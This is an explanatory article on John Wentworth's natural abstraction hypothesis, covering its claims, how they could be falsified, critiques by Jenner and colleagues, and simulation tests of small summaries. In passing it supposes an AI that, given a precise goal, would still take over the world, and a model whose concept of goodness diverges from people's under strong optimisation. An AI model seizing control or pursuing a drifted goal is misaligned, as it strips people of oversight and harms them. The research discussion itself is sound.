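# The natural abstraction hypothesis: falsifiable formulations and what would count against them

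## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis say, and what does testing it require?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world can be described by small summaries, that people use those summaries as their concepts, and that many other kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed it as part of his work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The conjecture spans physics, psychology and machine learning, and much of the debate about it concerns what evidence would count against it.

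### A gas in a box

One mole of gas in a sealed box contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A complete mechanical description lists three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers in all. An engineer needs almost none of them to predict how hard the gas will push on a piston. The gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure P from the volume V, the amount of gas n, the temperature T and a constant R.

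Temperature, pressure and volume together form an abstraction, which is a summary of a system that keeps the information useful for some predictions and discards the rest. But knowing the temperature barely helps to predict whether two particular molecules will collide in the next instant.

Wentworth explains why the summary works by appealing to chaos. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, he used the example of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles an observer's uncertainty about a ball's direction, so thirty collisions multiply it by about a billion, and even an excellent starting measurement soon becomes useless for working out where any ball is. The total energy stays predictable because collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the sum. The later post *Natural Latents: The Concepts*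 applies the same reasoning to a gas, where the average energy carries the information that stays relevant at later times and chaos quickly wipes out the rest.

Wentworth's term for what remains is information at a distance. It means what an observer can learn, from the state of one part of the world, about parts far away in space, time or causal steps. Call the nearby part X, any far-off part Y, and the summary f(X). The summary is sufficient when

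P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

In words, a person who knows only the summary f(X) can predict Y as well as a person who knows every detail of X. For the gas, X could be the molecules now and Y the same gas a minute later. The summary f(X) could then be the energy, volume and number of molecules.

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) gives another account of why temperature is a good summary. It says scientists favour quantities like temperature and pressure because these predict an observable of interest accurately and take little effort to measure and compute. On that account, the best summary depends on what somebody wants to predict. Wentworth, in a discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, instead described information at a distance as a property of the universe more than of the observer, and compared it to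 the conservation of energy. Minds with different purposes may end up with different concepts if purposes determine the summary, but they have a reason to agree if physics determines it. Both accounts lead to temperature in the case of a gas, so that example can't distinguish between them.

### The three claims

Wentworth published his statement of the hypothesis in April 2021, in a post that announced a project to test it. It has three parts:

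- Abstractability: for most physical systems, information at a distance fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts humans use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Here, a cognitive system is anything that models its surroundings to predict or act, such as a person, an animal or a trained neural network.

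Applied to the gas, abstractability means that a handful of numbers is enough. Human-compatibility means that "temperature" and "pressure", which people already talk about, are those numbers. Convergence means that a neural network trained on the behaviour of gases, without access to a physics textbook, would come to track something equivalent to temperature. Any one of these could be false while another is true. The world might have small summaries that nobody uses, or people might share concepts only because they share a type of brain. (Later writers have divided the three claims further.)

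Convergence concerns what happens inside a system, so matching behaviour is not enough to show it. When a reader asked Wentworth whether it would be enough for different systems to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, he said no, because two systems can behave identically and still use very different internal structures. For example, a network that predicts pressures from an enormous memorised table would match the physicist's answers without having the physicist's concept.

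### Why alignment researchers care

People have goals about things like trees, windows and other people, not about individual quantum field fluctuations, though physics describes the world at that level. An engineer who wants an AI system to protect a forest therefore has to convey the concept "forest" to it, and the system may divide the world into different concepts.

If the hypothesis is true, this problem becomes much easier. Researchers could look inside a neural network, find its representation of a tree (the pattern of internal activity that encodes one) and match it to the human concept. They could then specify human goals in terms the system already uses. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long summary and critique of Wentworth's work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, describes an especially fortunate case in which human values are themselves natural abstractions. Alignment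 would then mostly mean pointing the system at a concept it already has. If the hypothesis is false, the paper suggests, researchers may need to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts.

Wentworth does not think a precise specification would make a system safe. He wrote that an AI told exactly what "a strawberry on a plate" means would produce a real strawberry on a real plate, but would still be willing to take over the world in the process.

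Erik Jenner and colleagues agree that how far humans and machines share concepts is crucial to how hard alignment will be. They doubt Wentworth's further hope that a theory of abstraction would speed up alignment research generally by supplying good definitions of terms like "agency". To them, such terms seem more like mathematical concepts than physical ones. Wentworth accepts part of this. He told AXRP that his framework does not yet handle mathematical abstractions at all, though he expects it to generalise.

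### What makes a claim refutable

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts the universal claim "All swans are white", which one black swan would refute, with the existential claim "Unicorns exist", which no finite search can refute because there could still be a unicorn somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also required scientists to settle in advance which observations would count as a refutation.

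Wentworth's 2021 post contains sentences of both forms, and also sentences about "most" cases, which need separate treatment.

The universal form appears in his closing summary, where he wrote that subsystems with small summaries "are exactly" the objects, categories and concepts that people recognise. Read literally, "exactly" makes two universal claims. Every such subsystem corresponds to a human concept, and every human concept corresponds to such a subsystem. A single everyday concept with no small summary behind it would refute the sentence. Wentworth has described what that would look like: people use the same word, and whenever they try to talk to each other they get confused, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He does not defend the literal reading, however. In the AXRP interview he said that people use the natural abstractions "for the most part", and that some human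 concepts could miss them. (Whether this clarifies the original claim or weakens it is a separate dispute.)

The existential form appears in the same summary, where Wentworth wrote that "the physical world contains subsystems" whose far-reaching information fits in a small summary. The box of gas is enough to establish this. Nothing could refute it, because a researcher who found no small summary in a thousand systems would still have the rest of the universe to examine. The claim "There exist natural abstractions" is unfalsifiable for the same reason.

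Adding detail to an existential claim can make it testable. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his atomic theory, which gave them something definite to look for. Similarly, an experimenter could refute the claim that a particular box of gas has a summary of at most five numbers that predicts its state a minute from now.

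Abstractability is a claim about "most physical systems", so neither rule applies directly. One system without a small summary does not refute it, nor do ten. Popper met a similar difficulty with probability. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, so such a run does not logically contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Physicists reject such claims in practice because they have decided to treat very improbable results as ruled out. To test a claim about "most" systems, a researcher must similarly decide on the population of systems and the threshold for passing.

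Example – Testing a claim about "most" systems

Suppose a researcher publishes a list of several thousand simulated physical systems and draws 200 of them at random. A system passes if a summary with no more than 1% of its variables preserves at least 95% of the information the full state contains about distant variables. The researcher announces these figures before starting, and 60 of the 200 systems pass.

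The claim that most systems on the list have small summaries has failed, because 30% is too far below half to be due to sampling chance. A defender can still argue that the list was unrepresentative, but would then have to propose a better one.

The choice of which systems to test can decide the result. Textbooks contain the systems that scientists managed to summarise, so a sample of textbook systems would favour the hypothesis. Dividing the world into systems raises a similar problem. Wentworth wrote in his slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that "we can pick the chunks" so that their summaries come out small. If researchers can redraw the boundaries until a small summary appears, the claim about most systems reverts to a claim that some good division exists.

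The convergence claim has the same gap, because "a wide variety" is undefined. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Wentworth how many agents count as a lot and which class of agents he meant. Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address this yet. By 2023 he had a working answer, which Erik Jenner and colleagues report as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". This narrows the class of agents, but a tester would still need to know whether a given neural network belongs to it.

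### Auxiliary assumptions

Even a precisely worded claim does not produce a prediction on its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that experimenters always rely on auxiliary assumptions as well, for example about how their instruments work. When a prediction fails, the experimenter learns that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and the anomaly lasted until Einstein's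 general theory of relativity explained it. Both proposals were reasonable at the time.

Popper accepted such a rescue only if it led to new predictions that could fail. The hypothesis that Neptune existed met this standard because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. He called a rescue ad hoc if it added no new predictions.

Example – A failed test of convergence

A researcher trains two neural networks to predict the pressure in simulated boxes of gas, then compares their representations using a similarity score. The score is low.

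A supporter of the hypothesis could argue that the measure missed a real match. One network might store temperature in a single unit while the other spreads it across hundreds, and a score that compares the networks unit by unit would not detect that both represent it. If so, a simple decoder should recover the temperature from both networks.

The supporter could also say that the networks had not yet learned the task properly, in which case longer training should raise the score.

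The supporter could instead blame the choice of system. If the boxes held only five molecules each, an average may have been a poor guide to the pressure at any moment. If so, boxes with thousands of molecules should give a higher score.

All three replies are legitimate, because each gives the researcher a further test and a predicted result. If the decoder finds no temperature, and neither longer training nor larger boxes help, the supporter has used up these replies. If the supporter then answers only that the networks were "not the right kind of mind", this experiment can no longer count against the claim, and the researcher has nothing to check.

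Successful tests depend on auxiliary assumptions too. A reader of the *Project Update* asked Wentworth whether an experimenter who builds both the simulated world and the system that perceives it might unknowingly build human concepts into the result. Wentworth replied that his key results do not explicitly involve an observer, and that accurate predictions stay true in any notation. This is a good answer for the definition of information at a distance, but it is less reassuring for an experiment, because somebody still has to choose which world to simulate and which network to train.

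### What Wentworth could and could not test in 2021

In April 2021, Wentworth held that the hypothesis was mainly an empirical claim and that "we lack even the tools required to test it". He regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical, but saw convergence as a more mathematical claim that theorems would ideally establish, with experiments showing which theorems to look for.

Wentworth's plan was to start by simulating a system in low-level detail, computing its information at a distance, and counting how many numbers were needed to summarise it. Researchers would then check whether people recognised the summary as a familiar concept, and train various models on the same system to see whether they learned it. The eventual goal was what he called an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. The ultimate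 test would be to run it on the real world and see whether it returned recognisable human concepts.

The *Project Update*, about six months later, explains why none of these experiments had taken place. Computing information at a distance by brute force is #P-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Even writing down the answer can be impossible. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch can be in ten states, a full table of the possibilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth had hoped to get around this by treating complicated systems as approximately linear over small regions. That plan failed because of chaos, the same process that gives the gas its simple summary. Looking at a small region doesn't show which information chaos will erase.

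He turned to theory and proved that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. He then wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", while noting that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Erik Jenner and colleagues rejected this description, and they are right to, because abstractability is a claim about how small the summaries are and the theorem does not address their size.

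They also called the lack of major empirical tests, almost two years after the announcement, a worrying sign. Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all in a form outsiders could assess, and that he was still working out the details. He also warned that researchers are often not measuring what they think they are measuring, which is a risk in any experiment on the hypothesis.

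## Which separate claims does it contain, and how strong is each reading?

Wentworth's list of three claims omits several assumptions that the hypothesis relies on. In their 2023 critique, Erik Jenner and colleagues, who checked their understanding with Wentworth in person, split the hypothesis into nine claims. Claim 0 is a background assumption. Claims 1a to 1d form what they call the Universality Hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Claims 2a to 2d form the Redundant Information Hypothesis, that a particular kind of mathematics describes those abstractions well.

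| Claim | Content | Closest of Wentworth's three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows good abstractions. | Abstractability, in a loose form |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. | Convergence |
| 1b | The abstractions they use form a roughly discrete set. | None |
| 1c | Most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions. | None |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. | Human-compatibility for humans, convergence for models |
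| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. | The definition of a summary, which all three rely on |
| 2b | Two mathematical constructions define redundant information precisely. | None |
| 2c | Most information in the universe is not redundant. | Abstractability |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this. | The explanation for abstractability |

### What the nine claims mean

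Claim 0 is the loosest. For example, engineers can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages at certain points. They can usually ignore the exact voltages too, and treat the chip as a logic circuit. Each step discards almost all the detail, but engineers can still predict what the program will do. Wentworth's abstractability goes further by requiring the summary to keep the information that is relevant far away from the system.

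Cognitive systems are far smaller than the universe, so each has to throw most information away. According to claim 1a, they all choose what to keep from the same small pool. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out the effect of the hairs before it reaches the mouse. An animal with different goals would have no use for information about the hairs either.

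Two systems could still learn different abstractions from the pool and fail to understand each other. If claim 1c is true, this won't happen to general-purpose systems, such as people or advanced AI, because they can in principle learn any natural abstraction once they need it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn one from a few examples. Erik Jenner and colleagues add that a larger system may track things in more detail than a human brain can handle.

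Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both draw on the pool. It is weaker than the version in Wentworth's 2021 post, which uses the word "exactly", because it allows for humans using only part of the pool. Wentworth wrote less about the machine half, but without that half the hypothesis would be of little use to alignment researchers.

The remaining claims describe what is in the pool. Information is redundant if an observer can recover it from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer can calculate a gear's rotation rate from any small patch of its atoms by dividing their average speed v by the patch's distance r from the axle. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because an observer can't recover it from a patch on the far side of the gear.

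Claim 2a, that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, would mean very little if nearly all information were redundant. Claim 2c rules that out, and claim 2d explains why so little information is redundant. Things affect only their neighbours, so information has to pass through many layers of matter to get far, and noise at each layer destroys whatever does not pass through almost perfectly.

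Claim 2b contains two exact definitions. In the first, a researcher repeatedly picks a part of the system and redraws its state at random, given the current states of all the other parts. Any information about the original state that survives many redraws must have been in at least two parts. The second definition uses the smallest latent variable that makes the parts independent, which is closely related to natural latents. Wentworth told Erik Jenner and colleagues that he was less confident in claim 2b than in most of the other claims.

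### The gear and discreteness

A gearbox illustrates what claim 1a predicts. To predict how it will behave, an engineer needs only one number from each gear, its angle of rotation. A designer might instead track a gear's rotation speed ω, and a safety inspector its temperature T, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.

Claim 1a also permits something stranger. A system could track neither ω nor T, but only a mixture of the two:

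M = aω + bT, where a and b are fixed numbers.

Varying a and b gives a continuous range of slightly different abstractions. All these mixtures are functions of redundant information, so claim 2a permits them too.

Example – Two systems that track mixtures

One gear turns at 100 revolutions per minute and has a temperature of 40 °C. Another turns at 90 revolutions per minute and has a temperature of 50 °C.

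A system that tracks ω + T gets 140 for both gears and treats them as the same. A system that tracks ω + 1.1T gets 144 for the first and 145 for the second, so it treats them as different. Neither system can determine how fast either gear is turning.

Discreteness, claim 1b, is the claim that natural abstractions are separate items, with no continuous range of near-identical alternatives between them. Rotation speed is one item and temperature is another, and cognitive systems use either or both, but not arbitrary mixtures. (An experimenter could look for such mixtures inside trained networks.)

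Discreteness is hard to derive from the mathematics of information alone. A system that stores ω + T and ω − T has exactly the same information as one that stores ω and T, since half the sum of the two mixtures is ω and half their difference is T. Any reason to prefer the unmixed pair has to come from something other than information content. Erik Jenner and colleagues point out that no theorem in Wentworth's work shows discreteness. The theorems define the redundant information as a whole, without specifying how it divides into separate concepts.

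Wentworth argues for discreteness from language. People can work out what somebody means by an unfamiliar word from a few examples, which would be impossible if the word could have any of an astronomical number of meanings. This is good evidence that people choose from a limited set of meanings, but weaker evidence about machines, because the limit could come from the type of brain people share.

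A reader of the 2021 post doubted that the set was discrete. He compared concepts to the palette a program chooses when storing a picture in 100 colours, and asked whether they should vary continuously with small changes in a system's values, training or senses. Wentworth answered with a scatter plot of points in six clumps. Different clustering methods draw slightly different boundaries, but they find six clusters, or three, or two, rather than a continuous range of groupings. The set is therefore only approximately discrete. Erik Jenner and colleagues likewise allow some ambiguity around each abstraction, but too little for neighbouring abstractions to blend into each other.

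### Whether one claim can fail alone

Each of Wentworth's three claims could be false while the other two are true, so the claims are logically independent. Some of these cases, however, depend on how one reads "most" and "wide variety".

Human-compatibility and convergence can survive a partial failure of abstractability, but not a total one. Suppose most objects broadcast the exact motion of all their atoms, and the signal reached distant places undamaged. The information available far from such an object would be about as large as a full description of it. Suppose also that a minority of objects, including gears and stones, did not broadcast and had small summaries, and that people and neural networks formed concepts of these objects and treated everything else as noise. Abstractability would be false, because it is a claim about most systems, but human-compatibility and convergence would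 hold for the summaries that did exist. If every object broadcast in this way, there would be no small summaries to share.

Convergence can hold while human-compatibility fails. This would happen in a world where octopuses, neural networks and aliens all track the speed and temperature of gears, but people classify gears only by the phase of the moon on the day of manufacture, which nothing about a gear reveals. Convergence holds there because "a wide variety" of systems does not have to include humans. If the phrase meant "every cognitive system", convergence would imply human-compatibility, and no such world could exist. Some sceptics expect the real future to look a little like this, with powerful AI systems that model the world in similar ways to one another but not as people do.

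Convergence can fail even if the world has small summaries and people use them. For example, human brains might inherit a design that makes people track speed and temperature, while every other kind of mind has a single sensor that responds to both at once. If each sensor mixes the two differently, each of those minds tracks a different mixture, and none uses the summaries people use.

One of claims 1a and 2a can also be true without the other. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts that different systems often learn the same concepts, but not that this shows the concepts are summaries of information at a distance. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast and efficiently, although their ancestors were very different. Similarly, two learning systems may agree because they face similar data and pressures, and may stop agreeing when the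 architecture or the training changes.

A commenter who favours natural abstractions replied that the post had not clearly explained how the two cases would differ. In the commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to save time and memory, and these are close to universal. The reply is reasonable. Both positions expect similar systems to agree, so telling them apart requires systems that share those two pressures and very little else.

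### Weak, middle and strong readings

Each claim has weaker and stronger readings, and the stronger ones rule out more possible observations. The middle readings here are generally closest to what Wentworth and Erik Jenner and colleagues wrote.

| Claim | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading | Words that carry the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Some physical systems have small summaries. | Most physical systems have them. | Every physical system has one, and it keeps all information at a distance. | "some", "most", "every", "all" |
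| Human-compatibility | A few everyday concepts, such as temperature, match these summaries. | Most human concepts match them. | The summaries and human concepts correspond one to one. | "a few", "most", "exactly" |
| Convergence | Similar systems with similar training learn similar concepts. | A wide variety of systems learn approximately the same summaries. | Every capable system learns the same summaries. | "similar", "wide variety", "approximately", "every" |
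| Discreteness (1b) | Some natural abstractions have clear gaps around them. | The set is roughly discrete, with a little ambiguity around each item. | Each abstraction has exactly one correct version. | "some", "roughly", "exactly" |
| Learnability (1c) | People can learn one another's concepts from a few examples. | Most general systems can in principle learn the same abstractions, if these are not too complex for them. | Every general system can learn every natural abstraction. | "most", "in principle", "every" |
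| Redundant information (2a and 2b) | Some natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. | All of them are, but so are many other quantities. | One formula picks out the natural abstractions and nothing else. | "some", "all", "nothing else" |

Wentworth used more than one of these readings. In the closing summary of his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that "most high-level abstract concepts used by humans" are natural. In the next sentence, he used the word "exactly" from the strong reading. In the slides for his Topos Institute talk, he wrote "most human concepts".

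In the last column, "most" and "wide variety" describe a claim's breadth, meaning how many systems, concepts or minds it covers, while "approximately" and "exactly" describe how close the match has to be. A claim can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. For example, the claim that nearly every mind has some rough counterpart of "tree" is broad but loose, while the claim that two particular networks have identical concepts of "tree" is narrow but exact. A test therefore needs one threshold for breadth and another for closeness, and the 2021 post gives neither.

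"Wide variety" is also weaker than it may sound, because a hundred very different designs would qualify, yet they could be a tiny fraction of all possible minds. In their heading for the Universality Hypothesis, Erik Jenner and colleagues instead write "most cognitive systems", which is a claim about a majority. To test that, a researcher would first have to say how to count possible minds.

Supporters and sceptics agree on many of the weak readings. Erik Jenner and colleagues regard some version of claim 0 as uncontentious. They also think it clear that most possible abstractions are useless and that no reasonable system would learn them. They are less sure how much the abstractions of different systems overlap.

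Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point when he summarised the project for his Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that at least some weak versions "seem obviously true", and gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Even when asked an entirely new type of question, GPT-3 will almost certainly answer in real words rather than random characters, because it has learned English words as units. Shah considered the version Wentworth proposed to test "a lot stronger". The weak version is of limited interest because GPT-3 learned from text that people had already divided into words, so its success is weak evidence about whether a system that observes forests would form the concept of a tree.

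Open disagreement begins with the middle readings, especially those of convergence. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the AI risk writers most pessimistic about alignment, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems' concepts to be alien to people "at least in the places which matter". Someone could hold this view and still accept every weak reading in the table. For example, an AI system might share the human concepts of gears and temperature, and differ from people only on matters such as kindness or consent.

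### Useful and unique abstractions

John Maxwell, commenting on the 2021 post, divided the hypothesis differently. His useful abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries are good enough for broad classes of predictions. His unique abstraction hypothesis is that only one natural set of summaries exists, so people and AI systems will end up with the same ones.

Much of the evidence in the 2021 post supports only the first of these. In Wentworth's example of a sled on a slope, billions of variables could conceivably affect the sled's speed, from the weather to the positions of the planets, but experimenters get a consistent speed by controlling about a dozen. This shows that a good small summary exists, but it doesn't rule out that a different dozen variables might have worked just as well.

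Maxwell accepted the useful hypothesis and doubted the unique one. He argued that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although the people in them have nearly identical brains. He added that competing schools within one science would be odd if each phenomenon had a single natural theory. A supporter of the unique hypothesis can answer that some of these schools are mistaken, or that they study different parts of the same phenomenon.

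Another reader tried to reconcile the two hypotheses by suggesting that the complete summary of a system is unique, apart from differences in notation, and that each observer learns whatever part of it suits its senses and goals. Claim 1a has the same structure. But the gear shows that a unique summary can be divided in different ways. The summary may contain exactly the information in ω and T, while one observer learns ω, another learns T and a third learns a mixture. For the parts to be unique as well, the set has to be discrete.

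Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raised a related problem about human values. People describe what they want in many ways, each suited to a different context, and several of these descriptions are called "human values". Steiner argued that if one of them is a natural abstraction, nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees and that an AI system would use the most natural version. On this account, a concept is more natural the more learning algorithms favour it and the more simply it fits into an efficient model of the world.

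This reply gives a reason to expect one version to rank first, but it does not show that people want that version. A commenter raised this objection, since the post's own guess is that the most natural concept is something like a minimal core of ideal human values rather than the values themselves. The author answered that an AI system could pursue this core without endangering humanity's survival, which is a further claim that needs its own argument. A ranking also does not guarantee clear gaps between versions. Pure rotation speed could be only slightly more natural than a mixture with a trace of temperature, and a system with a slightly different history might then settle on the mixture.

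### Which readings the alignment benefits need

The benefits that the 2021 post promised, shared concepts and a precise way to specify them, do not all depend on the same readings.

An engineer who wants to find the concept "forest" inside a particular AI system needs only that system to have it, whether or not most minds do. The system's concept must closely match the human one, however, because a system that protects something slightly different from a forest might replace the trees with a plantation. Breadth across minds becomes valuable when researchers have to plan for systems that nobody can inspect because they do not exist yet.

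To convey a concept by example, the engineer also needs concepts to be discrete. If they varied continuously, a thousand photographs of forests would fit countless near-identical concepts, and the system could adopt any of them. If the nearest alternative to "forest" is clearly different, a modest number of examples will rule it out. Maxwell's weaker hypothesis leaves a more laborious route, in which researchers train a system to learn many useful abstractions and then check which of them correspond to human ones. Maxwell thought this might well be manageable, so he saw a method for checking that correspondence as the most promising part of Wentworth's project.

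Learnability matters when an AI system uses concepts that people do not have. If claim 1c is true, the people supervising the system could learn those concepts, much as a newcomer learns about snow. If it is false, the supervisors and the AI could both use natural abstractions, and the supervisors would still not understand what the AI was doing.

The mathematical claims support different hopes. Wentworth wants an exact description of abstractions so that researchers know what to look for inside a neural network and can define what it means for an agent to value something like an apple. Both uses need claim 2a and a definition at least as precise as those in claim 2b. Erik Jenner and colleagues doubt that the definition has to come first. They note that measure theory provides the foundations of probability theory, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it.

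None of the nine claims implies that human values are themselves natural abstractions, which would be the most fortunate case. Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less certain about the values people hold, chiefly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same question to Claude Opus 3, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Some people believe that training gave this model a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness, which would make it safer to give such systems more control. But the model's concept might match the human one only in familiar situations, and strong optimisation could then push it into cases where the two diverge. Agreement on ordinary examples is therefore too weak a reading of convergence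 to justify giving such systems more control. The match would also have to hold when a powerful system searches for extreme cases. The commenter who defended natural abstractions under the post guessed that the human concept of "good" is not one.

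## What would refute the claim that the world abstracts well?

A researcher can test abstractability, the claim that information at a distance usually fits in a small summary, by measuring how small the summary is. One way is to pick two distant regions of a system, calculate how much information they share, and find what fraction survives when a summary of n numbers replaces the first region. It supports the claim if that fraction climbs to nearly 100% within the first few numbers, and counts against it if the fraction climbs steadily until n approaches the number of variables in the region.

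### The curve for two Gaussian regions

The calculation is exact when the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Suppose regions A and B contain 100 variables each. The researcher finds the weighted sum of A's variables and the weighted sum of B's variables that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation, r₁, is the first canonical correlation. The researcher then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, and repeats this step until there are 100 pairs.

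A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy, or uncertainty, of ½ log₂(2πev) bits. Learning the other member of its pair reduces the variance to v(1 − r²). The drop in entropy is the information the pair shares, which comes to −½ log₂(1 − r²). The pairs are independent of one another, so these amounts add up:

I = −½ Σ log₂(1 − rᵢ²).

The best linear summary of n dimensions keeps the n pairs with the largest correlations.

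Example – Two systems that share about three bits

In a concentrated system, two of the 100 canonical correlations are 0.95 and 0.9, and the other 98 are 0.05 each. The strongest pair contributes 1.68 bits, the next 1.20 bits, and the 98 weak pairs together only 0.18 bits. The regions share about 3.05 bits, and a summary of two numbers keeps 94% of that.

In a diffuse system, all 100 canonical correlations are 0.2. Each pair contributes 0.029 bits, so the regions share about 2.95 bits. A summary of two numbers keeps 2% of that.

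| Dimensions in the summary | Information kept, concentrated system | Information kept, diffuse system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 2% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The diffuse system does not abstract well. Its regions share almost as much information as those of the concentrated system, but no small summary captures that shared information.

Using such a curve as evidence requires two precautions. The first is to limit what counts as a dimension. A single number with unlimited decimal places can store a hundred others by interleaving their digits, so every system would pass with n = 1 unless the summary has to be a smooth function of the region or have limited precision.

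The second is to check the correlations against chance. With 1,000 samples of two unrelated regions of 100 variables each, the largest estimated canonical correlations will be about 0.6, so sampling error could make unrelated regions look like a diffuse system that shares a lot of information. A researcher can measure this effect by shuffling the samples so that each state of A is matched with an unrelated state of B.

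### Wentworth's linear networks

Wentworth ran a test close to this one in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021). He simulated a network of 50,000 Gaussian variables spread over a plane, where each variable was a randomly weighted sum of some nearby variables plus random noise. He suggested picturing a solid object whose molecules interact elastically while heat jostles them.

He chose two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables and computed the matrix of covariances between them. The matrix's singular values measure the strength of the separate channels linking the two regions. At most seven were distinguishable from zero, and he thought the true number was probably about three. Other runs gave between two and five.

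A summary has to work for every distant region, so Wentworth repeated the calculation with a third region. Two of the numbers summarising the first region were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996.

Some compression was inevitable, because in a network with only local connections any information leaving a region must pass through the variables on its boundary. Wentworth checked whether this explained the result by enlarging the region step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the size of the summary stayed flat.

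He also tried conditions that might have produced a failure. With small weights, noise wipes out all the information before it gets far, and with large weights a single pattern dominates the whole network. Both give small summaries for uninteresting reasons, so he set the weights at the transition between the two. He then tried random graphs with no spatial layout, in which any two variables are only a few steps apart. On these graphs, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and those for different distant regions agreed only some of the time.

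This is good evidence that local interactions can produce small summaries that nobody designed into the system. But the network was linear, which made a favourable result likely. Passing through many linear layers multiplies many matrices together, and after enough multiplications a few directions usually dominate.

The measurement could also have missed channels that carry real information. In the comparison with the third region, the largest singular value was about 7.5 × 10¹¹. Wentworth trusted the calculation to about eight digits, so he could not tell any singular value below roughly 7,500 from numerical error. Covariance depends on how widely the variables fluctuate, so an informative channel between variables with small fluctuations could fall below that limit. Canonical correlations would put every channel on the same scale from 0 to 1, although computing them here would require more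 precise arithmetic.

A reader raised a different doubt, that the networks leave out a large class of real systems. Animals and machines often hold some quantity steady by adjusting many parts at once, as a body does with its temperature. Randomly chosen weights would almost never produce such coordination.

Chaos blocked Wentworth's plan to extend the method to more realistic systems. As he explained in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a chaotic system eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state after a long loop through very different states. A linear approximation is accurate only near the starting point. It can show how fast neighbouring paths separate, but not which information survives, because that depends on the whole loop.

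### Testing a simulation with its Jacobian

Wentworth suggested another test, in which a researcher simulates a physical object, such as a piece of cloth or jelly, and computes the simulation's Jacobian. This is a table of how much each final variable changes when each initial variable is changed slightly. If only a few of the Jacobian's singular values are large, a few combinations of the initial variables determine nearly everything about the outcome. Wentworth also predicted that these combinations would roughly correspond to recognisable objects in the simulation.

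The reader first tried it with five particles, joined by springs into a group of three and a group of two, over 200 steps. Later versions ran for more than 1,000 steps with hundreds of particles, and included wheels that bounced off each other. The values in the Jacobian exploded, even in a configuration so stable that the reader had expected them to shrink towards zero.

Wentworth had warned that exponentially large values probably mean chaos. He noted that bouncing wheels could be chaotic like billiard balls, but thought microscopic chaos more likely because the simulation had a lot of friction. The reader similarly guessed that the leftover motion of individual particles might be extremely sensitive to the starting conditions while the wheels as a whole behaved predictably.

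If so, the simulation had the kind of small summary that the hypothesis predicts, but the test could not detect it. A test based on derivatives measures sensitivity, which in a chaotic system is very different from the information that survives, so an exploding Jacobian is not evidence against abstractability.

In *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, Wentworth (2023) avoided chaos by applying the method to a system without motion. He placed two clusters of particles at random in separate cubes and calculated the gravitational potential that the first cluster produces at each particle in the second. The published code uses 500 particles in the first cluster and 450 in the second, so the first has 1,500 coordinates.

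The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components predicted the potentials to within about 14%. Adding more barely reduced the error until there were enough to reach the next step, and after about 120 components only numerical error remained.

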